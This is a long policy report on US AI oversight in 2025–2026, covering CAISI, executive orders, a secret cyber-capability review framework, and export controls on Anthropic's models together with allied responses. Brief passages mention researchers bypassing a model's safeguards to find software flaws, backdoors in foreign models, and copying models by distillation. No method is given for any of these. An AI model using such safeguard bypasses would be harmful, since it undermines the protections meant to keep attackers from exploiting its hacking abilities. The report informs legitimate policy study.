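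The guidance leaves out the tests that governments probably care about most. It does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous, or the special problems of testing agents. It also does not explain how to interpret results. The Network plans to address agent testing next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

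Britain coordinates the Network, but the guidance builds mainly on an American document, NIST AI 800-2. This CAISI draft on benchmark tests was open for public comment until 31 March 2026 (NIST, 2026). The Network notes that what it calls "capability elicitation", getting the best performance out of a model, is called "performance optimisation" in the NIST draft.

### Technical standards

A technical standard is a document for repeated use that a recognised body approves by consensus. It might define terms or describe a test. Companies usually adopt standards voluntarily, but governments can refer to them in laws, so countries and companies have a strong reason to influence the text early.

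The best-known international AI standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which have a joint committee on AI called SC 42. Countries take part through national standards bodies. The American body, ANSI, is a private non-profit, so NIST's experts work alongside company engineers and cannot decide the American position alone. NIST also coordinates other federal agencies' work on AI standards.

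The plan for global engagement that Biden's 2023 order required is still the fullest account of what the department wants from this work. NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) sorts possible subjects by how ready they are:

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Urgently needed and ready | Terminology, testing methods, ways of tracing the origin of digital content, security and privacy |
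| Needed, but the science is less mature | Energy use of AI models, datasets for testing |
| Needed, but much basic research comes first | Explaining how a model reaches its outputs, designing how people and AI work together |

NIST's main worry about moving too fast was that a standard written ahead of the science might be useless or even technically incoherent. The differences in the Llama pilot suggest this caution was reasonable even for testing methods, which the plan ranks among the most urgent topics. NIST also recommended that American officials join early research, help people from more countries participate, and discuss standards in diplomatic meetings.

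Where countries already have their own guidelines, NIST makes "crosswalks", tables that match parts of its AI Risk Management Framework with parts of another document. It has produced them with Singapore and Japan. The row below illustrates the method using the OECD's AI principles.

| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | OECD AI Principles |
|---|---|
| "Secure and resilient" | "Robustness, security and safety" |

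A company that has documented its security under the NIST framework could use the crosswalk row to find where the same evidence belongs under the OECD principles. The match is only partial because the OECD has one principle for robustness, security and safety, whereas NIST treats "valid and reliable" and "safe" as separate characteristics. The company would also need evidence from those parts of the NIST framework. A crosswalk can save staff a lot of searching, but it does not make compliance with one document count as compliance with the other. The 2024 plan recommended continuing to align different frameworks but described a common standard as preferable where possible.

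In April 2025, three months after Trump revoked the order that had required the plan, NIST reissued the plan with only "minor editorial updates", according to *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, 2025). NIST still drew on the plan in a 2026 report about how to measure the effects of AI standards.

### What changed in June 2025

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI and gave it a new list of tasks. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that national security had served too long as a cover for censorship and regulation. Seven months earlier, TIME reported, Raimondo had told the Network's founding meeting that it was not smart to advance AI as fast as possible "without thinking of the consequences".

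CAISI would still write guidelines, sign voluntary agreements with developers and test models for risks to national security. Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". He also expanded its work on foreign AI, asking it to assess how capable rival countries' systems were, how widely people were adopting them, and whether they contained hidden "backdoors".

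The largest change for foreign partners was an instruction to CAISI to represent the United States abroad and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* described this as a new international focus. It puts CAISI in an awkward position with the EU's AI Office, a fellow member of the Network that also enforces EU rules on general-purpose models. CAISI may now discuss test methods with the AI Office and also object to the rules that the office uses such tests to enforce.

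CAISI must also help to "ensure US dominance of international AI standards". This is hard to reconcile with the plan NIST had reissued only weeks before, under which standards need to look neutral between nations to be adopted worldwide. American experts can still win support for a good proposal, but foreign delegates who have read Lutnick's statement may be more suspicious of that proposal.

### How much of the old mission survived

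Good evidence suggests that the mission narrowed. The institute's original work included AI-generated content, and it issued guidance on the subject when the Network was founded. Lutnick's task list does not mention this subject or wider effects on society. The American institute and the Network also dropped "safety" from their names within six months of each other. The United States gave up the leading role in the Network, and the published accounts of the last two joint exercises do not include it.

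Some evidence suggests continuity in the institute's work. Cybersecurity and biology were already two of the three subjects in the o1 evaluation, so Lutnick's "demonstrable risks" covered much of the existing testing. The institute also kept TRAINS, its taskforce of national security experts from other agencies. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* records that experts from more than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026. The concern about foreign rules was not entirely new either, since the Biden administration had founded the Network partly to prevent a patchwork of them.

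The agreements with developers are the clearest sign of growth. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before and after release. CAISI's 2024 partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Axios noted that the institute had kept testing models, although people had expected it to turn from safety to acceleration.

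CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That is far more than the two joint tests of late 2024. Developers frequently gave CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers could see what the underlying model could do. Government experts could also test models in classified settings. The announcement does not list the models or give results, so outsiders cannot judge from it how thorough the tests were or whether developers changed anything in response.

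The view that the core survived is more convincing for domestic testing than for cooperation abroad. When the institute announced its first developer agreements in August 2024, it named the British institute as a partner in giving feedback. The May 2026 announcement mentioned no foreign institute and listed understanding "the state of international AI competition" among the purposes of the agreements. CAISI still shares methods with its allies, as the Network's guidance shows, but access to models became a source of friction in 2026 with a request to withhold them from British testers.

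## What the executive orders of 2025 and 2026 changed

CAISI's cooler relations with foreign partners matched Trump's instructions to the whole government. Biden's 2023 order had told departments to promote safety guidelines and voluntary commitments abroad, but in 2025 Trump told them to sell American AI abroad and keep it away from rivals. In June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking, he told agencies to arrange early access to such models but gave them no instructions about allies.

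### The 2025 orders and the AI Action Plan

Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed on 23 January 2025, directed his advisers on science, AI and national security to write an action plan and to review everything agencies had done under the revoked 2023 order, according to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile. It assigned no diplomatic tasks. The review could have ended the Commerce Department's work on foreign standards, but NIST reissued its standards plan that April, which suggests that officials kept technical work they still found useful.

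The White House released the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. It contained more than 100 policy directives for agencies, and one of its three parts dealt with international diplomacy and security, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). The international part gave the Commerce Department several jobs:

- collect industry proposals for AI export packages and arrange secure, government-approved deals with allies;
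- look into chips that can verify their own location, to keep them out of countries of concern;
- check more often how foreign buyers use chips, especially in high-risk regions where the department has no export control officers;
- write new export controls on components of chip-making equipment;
- have CAISI test frontier models for national security risks, and rivals' systems for weaknesses and foreign influence.

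Biden's order had also asked the Commerce Department to promote American risk-management documents abroad, but most of the tasks the 2025 and 2026 orders gave the department concerned who could buy American technology and what buyers could do with it.

The plan showed distrust of the forums where the United States had worked on AI with its allies. It listed the G7 and the OECD among the bodies that had proposed AI governance frameworks, and said that too many of these efforts had favoured burdensome regulation or vague "codes of conduct". It did not name the Hiroshima code, though the description could fit it. The State and Commerce departments were to stay in these bodies and argue for approaches that promoted innovation and reflected American values. CAISI used almost the same words about the International Network in February 2026.

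The plan directed Commerce to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. NIST had matched that framework with Japanese and Singaporean guidance in crosswalk tables, which edits made for domestic political reasons could put out of date.

On the day he released the plan, Trump also signed Executive Order 14320, which created the American AI Exports Program. As Akin Gump describes it, the programme works in four steps:

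1. The Commerce Department sets up the programme within 90 days, in consultation with the State Department and the White House science office.
2. After a public call, companies have 90 days to propose "full-stack" packages, which combine hardware, software and AI models.
3. The government gives selected proposals priority status. Every proposal must comply with American export law.
4. A group chaired by the Secretary of State coordinates loans, loan guarantees and risk insurance for the chosen packages.

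The order did not make this support conditional on following the Hiroshima code. That was a missed opportunity if the administration wanted to strengthen the code.

In December 2025 Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal funding, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

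### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 responded to a particular danger, that a new model might help criminals or hostile states find flaws in software faster than anyone could repair them. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. For a company that chooses to take part, the process set out in the order runs roughly as follows:

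1. While a model is still in development, the company asks the government whether it is a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials measure the model's cyber capabilities with a classified benchmarking process.
3. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive systems, decides whether the model is over the threshold.
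4. If it is, the company can give the government access to it for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
5. The company and the government together select "trusted partners", who get the model before other customers.

Early access for trusted partners is meant to give defenders a head start. A bank could use the model to find and fix flaws in its own software before criminals had the same tool. In the order, Trump also told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Treasury was to form a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate how vulnerabilities are found and patches distributed.

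Under the order's wording, the 30-day limit applies to the government's access before the company releases the model to trusted partners. The order doesn't limit how long those partners have the model before the public does, so the public could wait well over a month. Breaking Defense (2026) instead described the limit as early access for agencies and trusted partners in the 30 days before publication. According to Mondaq, an earlier proposal had a 90-day review period.

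The order also rules out using section 3 to create a mandatory licence or permit for AI models. This gives developers limited protection, because the clause covers only that section and the order's general provisions preserve agencies' powers under other laws. The Commerce Department, for example, kept its authority over exports and used it against Anthropic ten days later.

The arrangement differs from Biden's in almost every respect, as the table shows.

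| | Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Above a published amount of computing power | Above a classified threshold for cyber capability |
| Who is in charge | Commerce | Treasury, the NSA and CISA |
| What developers do | Must send reports | May give access to the model |
| What the government learns | Training plans, security measures and the company's own test results | What its own testers find |
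| International work | A separate section with tasks for several departments | None |

Trump's threshold, which is based on hacking ability, targets the danger better than Biden's, which was based on computing power, because a small model that hacks well is more dangerous than a large one that does not. But a company could work out whether its model had crossed Biden's threshold, and so could a foreign government that knew roughly how much computing power the developer had used. Under Trump's order, companies and foreign governments depend on what American officials choose to share.

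### Commerce moves to the side

Under Biden's order, Commerce collected the reports and also led much of the work with foreign governments. Trump's order puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of designing the framework. They must consult Commerce, through the director of NIST, along with the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. The order does not require the NSA director to consult Commerce about the threshold. It also does not mention CAISI, although testing advanced models is CAISI's job.

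This probably made sense to people worried mainly about hacking, since the NSA knows more about cyberattacks than a standards agency does. But foreign testing institutes deal with CAISI, while the NSA has close partners in allied intelligence services. A classified benchmark therefore does not prevent cooperation, but it tends to move the work away from the scientists who built the International Network and into channels that most of the Network's members may not be able to use.

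The order names no foreign government, testing institute, G7 process or summit. It refers to other countries only indirectly, as "external threats" and "adversaries". It neither bars allies from becoming trusted partners nor directs agencies to consider them. The omission is striking because the G7 leaders were due to meet two weeks later, and several of the companies concerned had promised in Seoul to take advice on risk thresholds from outside experts and governments.

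### The framework of August 2026

On 3 August, the White House said it had completed the framework on time, but would not describe its contents. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. A White House official told Axios, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them." The next day, officials went through the text with a larger group of companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* and Forlini (2026) in Fortune both reported that officials had no plans to publish it.

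Most of what outsiders know about the text comes from people who attended or heard about those meetings. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, the text defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. During the government's review, the developer has to limit its employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log who uses it. Officials from several agencies carry out the review. They reportedly asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release rather than early versions.

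The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption. The exemption fits the Action Plan, which encouraged open models, and it spares smaller developers a burdensome process. It is harder to defend on security grounds. A company can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards after release, but nobody can recall downloaded weights, so a review before release would be more useful for an open model than for a closed one with the same hacking ability. The strongest open models come from Chinese developers, who would be unlikely to volunteer for review.

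Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment, and the British government did not respond to several requests. The question was still open in October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed among the unknowns whether the framework would stop developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The British institute had tested Claude and o1 before their release, and such a restriction could end this kind of testing.

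### The attempt to get it published

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against the abuse of executive power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the group argued that officials were choosing which products companies could release and which customers could have them, without any legal basis or oversight.

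The lawsuit has produced little information. The AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus read an early batch of 132 pages from the White House science office and found nearly all of it redacted (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 remaining records, despite an agreement with the group in September (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

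The government did have to list the records it was withholding. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 records, dated from 25 June to 17 September, are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners were cleared for early access to a covered model. Officials were therefore approving partners more than five weeks before they finished the framework. They also told Protect Democracy that the names came from confidential customer lists submitted to the government. This suggests that the joint selection in the order works mainly by companies proposing customers and officials approving them.

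The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and would reveal confidential business information. Both are plausible reasons for withholding parts of the records. For example, a public description of the cyber benchmark might help developers train models to pass it, or show attackers what American defenders fear. But both are weaker reasons for withholding the entire framework, which the official quoted in August had apparently regarded as unclassified.

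No release or revision of the framework had become public by early December 2026. The administration has added other related initiatives. Duball reported on 30 September, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which includes promises on independent audits and internal controls. Its format is similar to that of Biden's July 2023 commitments.

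In early October Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a White House task force led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026). *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force had adopted its charter by mid-October. Its findings are due in early 2027 and could lead to much of the current arrangement being replaced.

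### Is it a licensing system?

PBS quoted the administration's denial that it was overseeing all new models, which it said would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". The law largely supports this denial. Just Security pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have created a permit system without using an existing statute, which the order does not do, or getting a new one from Congress. Courts would soon stop an attempt to run one without that authority.

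The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary "in name only". Conner, who also wrote the October article on open questions, relies on two events in June. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models, which showed every other developer what a dispute with the administration could lead to. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned an open launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that it had changed the plan at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

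The OpenAI case is the better evidence of the two. Export controls are binding and have their own legal basis, and a government might use them in an emergency even without a voluntary scheme. OpenAI gave up a launch it wanted because officials asked, and then waited for their approval. But this happened before the framework existed, while the rules were unfinished, and a good framework might have made the process shorter or more predictable.

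Several observers less hostile to the order share part of the concern. Mondaq noted that a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation, so participation may be close to mandatory in practice. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order a step in the right direction and welcomed the voluntary process, but he told PBS that giving the NSA director so much discretion set a "dangerous precedent".

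"Licensing" fairly describes the incentives but overstates the legal position, because a developer that releases a covered model without asking breaks no rule in the order. A formal licence would also give companies protections they now lack, such as published criteria, a deadline for a decision and a right to go to court. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and proposes that Congress allow temporary restrictions on dangerous models, subject to disclosure and judicial review.

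Secrecy also affects competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, observed that the companies that had read the rules were the big ones, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A start-up with a capable closed model might not find out that it needed to talk to the NSA until a rival had finished doing so.

### Exports as a substitute for shared rules

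The G7 tries to align countries' AI policies by agreeing on a text, which each government then applies as it sees fit. The exports programme could bring countries into line without their governments endorsing any principle, because a country that buys American chips, data centres and models as a package also adopts many of the technical standards built into them and has to accept the conditions of American export law. Akin Gump described the Action Plan's stated aim as making American technology the global standard.

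The administration can also bargain with one country at a time, which gives it more leverage than it has in a group that works by consensus. It took this approach in its technology deals with the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea in autumn 2025, and in its handling of chips. In May 2025 it rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that sorted countries into tiers for access to advanced chips and would also have created an export category for model weights, according to the Harvard Law Review. The administration promised a replacement. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* set out options ranging from stricter worldwide licensing to controls aimed at places where smuggling was common. Without a general rule, more depended on what each government could negotiate.

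Export controls limit these sales and, unlike any G7 text, are legally binding. On 15 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced an interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips. Chinese developers that could not import Nvidia's best chips had been able to rent them in data centres in other countries. The bureau said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule would bring protections for remote access closer to the existing controls on physical shipments.

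The bureau wanted to stop anyone from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions, so the rule applies well beyond China and the United States. A data centre company in one of those countries may now have to choose between American chips and some of its foreign customers, whatever its own government thinks of the policy. No company has had to make such a choice because it signed the Hiroshima code.

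Commerce issued the rule, but according to the bureau's announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule. The Treasury was also among the lead agencies in the June order, so a foreign government that wants to influence American AI policy can no longer assume that Commerce is the right place to start. The vocabulary has also changed. In May, American officials joined the G7 in endorsing "secure, responsible and trustworthy" AI, whereas the announcement refers to "super intelligence" chips and servers.

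### The cases for and against

The administration sees AI as a race in which the winner's technology becomes everyone's standard. On that view, Chinese companies can sign up customers while governments spend a year negotiating a non-binding text. Export packages give partner countries technology they can use and American finance to help pay for it, and the government can still block sales that threaten security. The Bureau of Industry and Security described promoting American technology for legitimate commerce as compatible with preventing its exploitation. A similar defence of the June order is that hacking tools were improving within months, and officials could set up a voluntary process in 60 days, which was faster than legislation or diplomacy.

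Klare (2026), in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw the June order and a national security memorandum four days later as a sign that the administration had become more cautious after giving companies a relatively free hand. Many people who worry about severe risks would welcome that change but object to how it was made. Nobody outside the process can check whether the tests are good, and the Brennan Center (2026) feared that the "chaotic" ban on foreigners' use of Anthropic's Fable 5 previewed how the administration would regulate AI.

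More commercially minded critics think the policy could defeat its own purpose. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on the release and export of frontier models could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell their own models abroad. The problem is especially serious for the exports programme, under which foreign buyers would depend on American models for years. After the events of June, buyers have reason to doubt that supply is secure, and may keep a downloadable Chinese model in reserve even if it is less capable.

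Shared rules might not have reassured that buyer, because the Hiroshima code is addressed to developers and has never required any government to let them sell.

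## The 2026 disputes over allied access to American models

In 2026 the US government twice restricted who outside the country could use or test American AI models. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models. In September the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) until American agencies had tested them. Commerce lifted its restrictions after 18 days, and a British newspaper reported in October that the White House had dropped its request. G7 governments discussed access to American models in June and the security of frontier models in October, but they published no agreement that would prevent similar restrictions.

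### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer put the deadline at 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

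The letter made no exception for allies. A bank in Toronto came under the same ban as a military laboratory in Moscow.

Commerce cited national security in the letter but gave no specific reason. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Officials feared that attackers could do the same.

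Anthropic thought this was a poor reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users. It tested several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same flaws. If so, switching off Fable 5 did little to hinder attackers. The company also argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, and that applying this standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

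The administration also objected to Anthropic's conduct. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official complained that the company had been unwilling to address the government's concerns and had lost the government's trust. Outsiders cannot easily judge that complaint because the conversations were private. Anthropic has the better evidence on the technical question. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, later examined both the original safeguards and an improved version and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

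Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe release. It wanted Congress to set out a fair and transparent process for doing so, and said the directive did not meet that standard.

### Is using a chatbot an export?

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which lets its Bureau of Industry and Security tell a single company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public comment that usually precedes a new regulation. The bureau had already sent such letters to Nvidia about sales to China, but according to HSF Kramer, the government had never before used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model.

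Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the two authorities that Commerce cited. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act on interim controls for emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by users from specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. That regulation was an odd choice for a ban on all foreigners, and Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses it had in mind.

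There is also some doubt whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner types a question and reads the answer. For foreigners inside the United States, Commerce relied on the "deemed export" rule, under which a California company that gives controlled source code to a visiting French engineer is exporting it to France. But the rule applies to a "release" of technology or source code, and a user of Fable 5 sees neither its code nor its weights. In 2016 the bureau explained that potential access to a technology is not a release. It has also classified cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

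Commerce's best reply is probably that users can copy a model's abilities without seeing its weights. They can do this through distillation, which means sending a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this. But the rules for ordinary software count against the argument, because they exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports. They do so even though a programmer can, with enough effort, work back from object code to something like the source code.

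Lawfare, a legal publication, found the export control framework at least "facially plausible", and a better basis than the government had when it tried earlier in the year to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that the directive's legal backing was "novel and uncertain". Both assessments can be right, since no court has tested the theory.

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, sued on 23 June, a week before Commerce withdrew the controls. Allied governments were in a weaker position than either company. The licence requirement applied to Anthropic, so they could not apply for a licence themselves and could only lobby.

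### How access returned

Commerce relaxed the controls in two stages. On 26 June it cleared Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). Anthropic described these partners as a set of American organisations. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed this on X, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July.

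When the controls ended, only some users regained access to Mythos 5. Anthropic was still working with the US government to extend access to its other Glasswing partners, domestic and international. Foreign partners were therefore waiting for Washington's agreement even though the licence requirement no longer applied.

According to Lutnick's letter of 30 June, Anthropic had committed to detect and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for present and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to meet these commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane noted that the letter contained no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

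Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but rejected more harmless requests from programmers. It promised the US government expanded early access to important models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research. Anthropic hoped the arrangement could become a template for global coordination, but its announcement contained no matching promises to other governments.

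HSF Kramer noticed that Anthropic had also updated its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply with the directive. This change may matter more to foreign users if there is another ban. The June ban also hit American customers, who had good reason to complain to their own government. A company that knows its users' nationalities could cut off only foreign nationals, and the government would then face less domestic pressure to lift the ban.

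### What Canada and the Europeans wanted

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, took the directive as a warning about dependence. *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (Gillies and Ma, 2026) reports his comments in Ireland on 14 June, the day before the G7 summit. "Nobody has done anything wrong in the situation," he said, but Canada would be doing something wrong if it did not diversify. He connected AI with trade. More than 70% of Canada's exports go to the United States, and he wants to double exports to other countries within a decade. Earlier in June his government had announced a plan to help middle powers develop an alternative to the biggest AI companies.

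European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier accepted that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns, but called these a shared challenge and said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, described Europe as an economic opportunity and not a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI after US blocks Anthropic models*).

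European leaders made much the same case to Trump and the company heads at the summit, according to The National. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued that European and American financial systems are interconnected, so both sides gain if Europeans can safely use the best models. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz hoped for close coordination with Washington but admitted that Europe had to catch up. None of them disputed that a government may hold back a dangerous model, and von der Leyen praised American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly.

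In Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*, a White House official said the president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies" but was still dealing with the security concerns about Anthropic's model.

Carney's answer is more durable, because a country with its own supplier does not need an exemption, but it is also much slower and more expensive. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reported that a group of companies including BAE Systems planned a "fully sovereign" British frontier model, but expressed doubt that such projects would bring real independence. Meanwhile, European governments kept working with Washington. According to Axios's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain alliance, in the last week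 of June, while the restrictions were still partly in force.

Some Americans shared the allies' frustration. Kerry (2026) argued in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* that the directive undercut the administration's own AI exports programme.

### What the Evian summit adopted

The G7 leaders met at Evian on 15–17 June, while both models were still offline. On the sidelines of the opening dinner, allied delegations discussed access to American models, mainly with Lutnick. On the last day, the leaders had a working lunch with company heads about the safe, rapid and effective deployment of AI. Trump sat between Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Alexandr Wang of Meta were also on the guest list.

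The French hosts had also invited smaller companies, including Canada's Cohere, France's Mistral, Germany's Black Forest Labs, Italy's Domyn, Japan's Sakana AI and Britain's Synthesia (Associated Press, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, 2026). In *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (2026), Bitter interprets the guest list as a sign that the other members wanted their own technology as well as access to America's. Several guests had a commercial interest in that view. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, went to Evian to extend his company's "sovereign AI" partnerships to all the G7 countries.

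G7 leaders adopted nine statements unanimously, none specifically about AI. The main passage on frontier AI is one paragraph in the statement on economic growth. In it, the leaders asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss emerging opportunities and potential risks" from AI, including in the financial sector. They also wanted the G7's cyber expert group to share more information, "as appropriate", and encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk to existing G7 groups.

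The same statement calls on all countries to "avoid arbitrary export restrictions", but it does so in a passage on energy and commodities, so a government that wants access to an AI model cannot rely on it.

President Emmanuel Macron went further in his closing remarks. In *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* (2026), he argued that frontier models must not reach authoritarian regimes or people who threaten cybersecurity, but that "a lack of cooperation between democracies" could not be the answer. He said the participants had agreed to build a platform on which democracies would set common standards and share information about security. Ministers were to finalise the work in September. None of the nine statements he listed covered the platform, so the public evidence for this agreement is mainly his word.

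| Subject | Status at the end of the summit |
|---|---|
| Finance ministers and central banks to discuss AI's opportunities and risks | Adopted in the growth statement |
| More information sharing through the cyber expert group | Adopted in the growth statement |
| Talks between cybersecurity agencies and G7 groups | Encouraged in the growth statement |
| Safer digital services, including conversational AI, for children | Adopted in a separate statement on minors |
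| A platform for democracies to set common standards on frontier AI | Announced by Macron as agreed |
| Access to American models for "trusted partners" | Only discussed |

RUSI concluded that the meeting between leaders and companies produced nothing definite and that they did not discuss the directive. This is compatible with the reports of talks about access, since The National had heard that the Europeans planned to use the lunch to lobby for trusted status and avoid the feud between Trump and Anthropic.

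### What became of the trusted partners scheme

Three diplomatic sources described the idea in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). A limited number of trusted partners would get American frontier models and be exempt from the ban on foreign nationals. They would use the models to strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China. To persuade Washington, supporters also argued that allies who exchange innovations with the United States would help it keep China from catching up.

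The sources said that the partners "could be countries or companies", which left open how an ally's organisations would qualify. If the United States trusted France as a country, a French hospital might qualify because it was in France. If it trusted individual companies, American officials would have to clear the hospital themselves, and the French government would have no more say than before. Executive Order 14409 also uses the term "trusted partners", but for customers who get a model early, and the letter of 26 June used it for American organisations. Because the term was used in these different ways, an ally could not take it as a promise of access.

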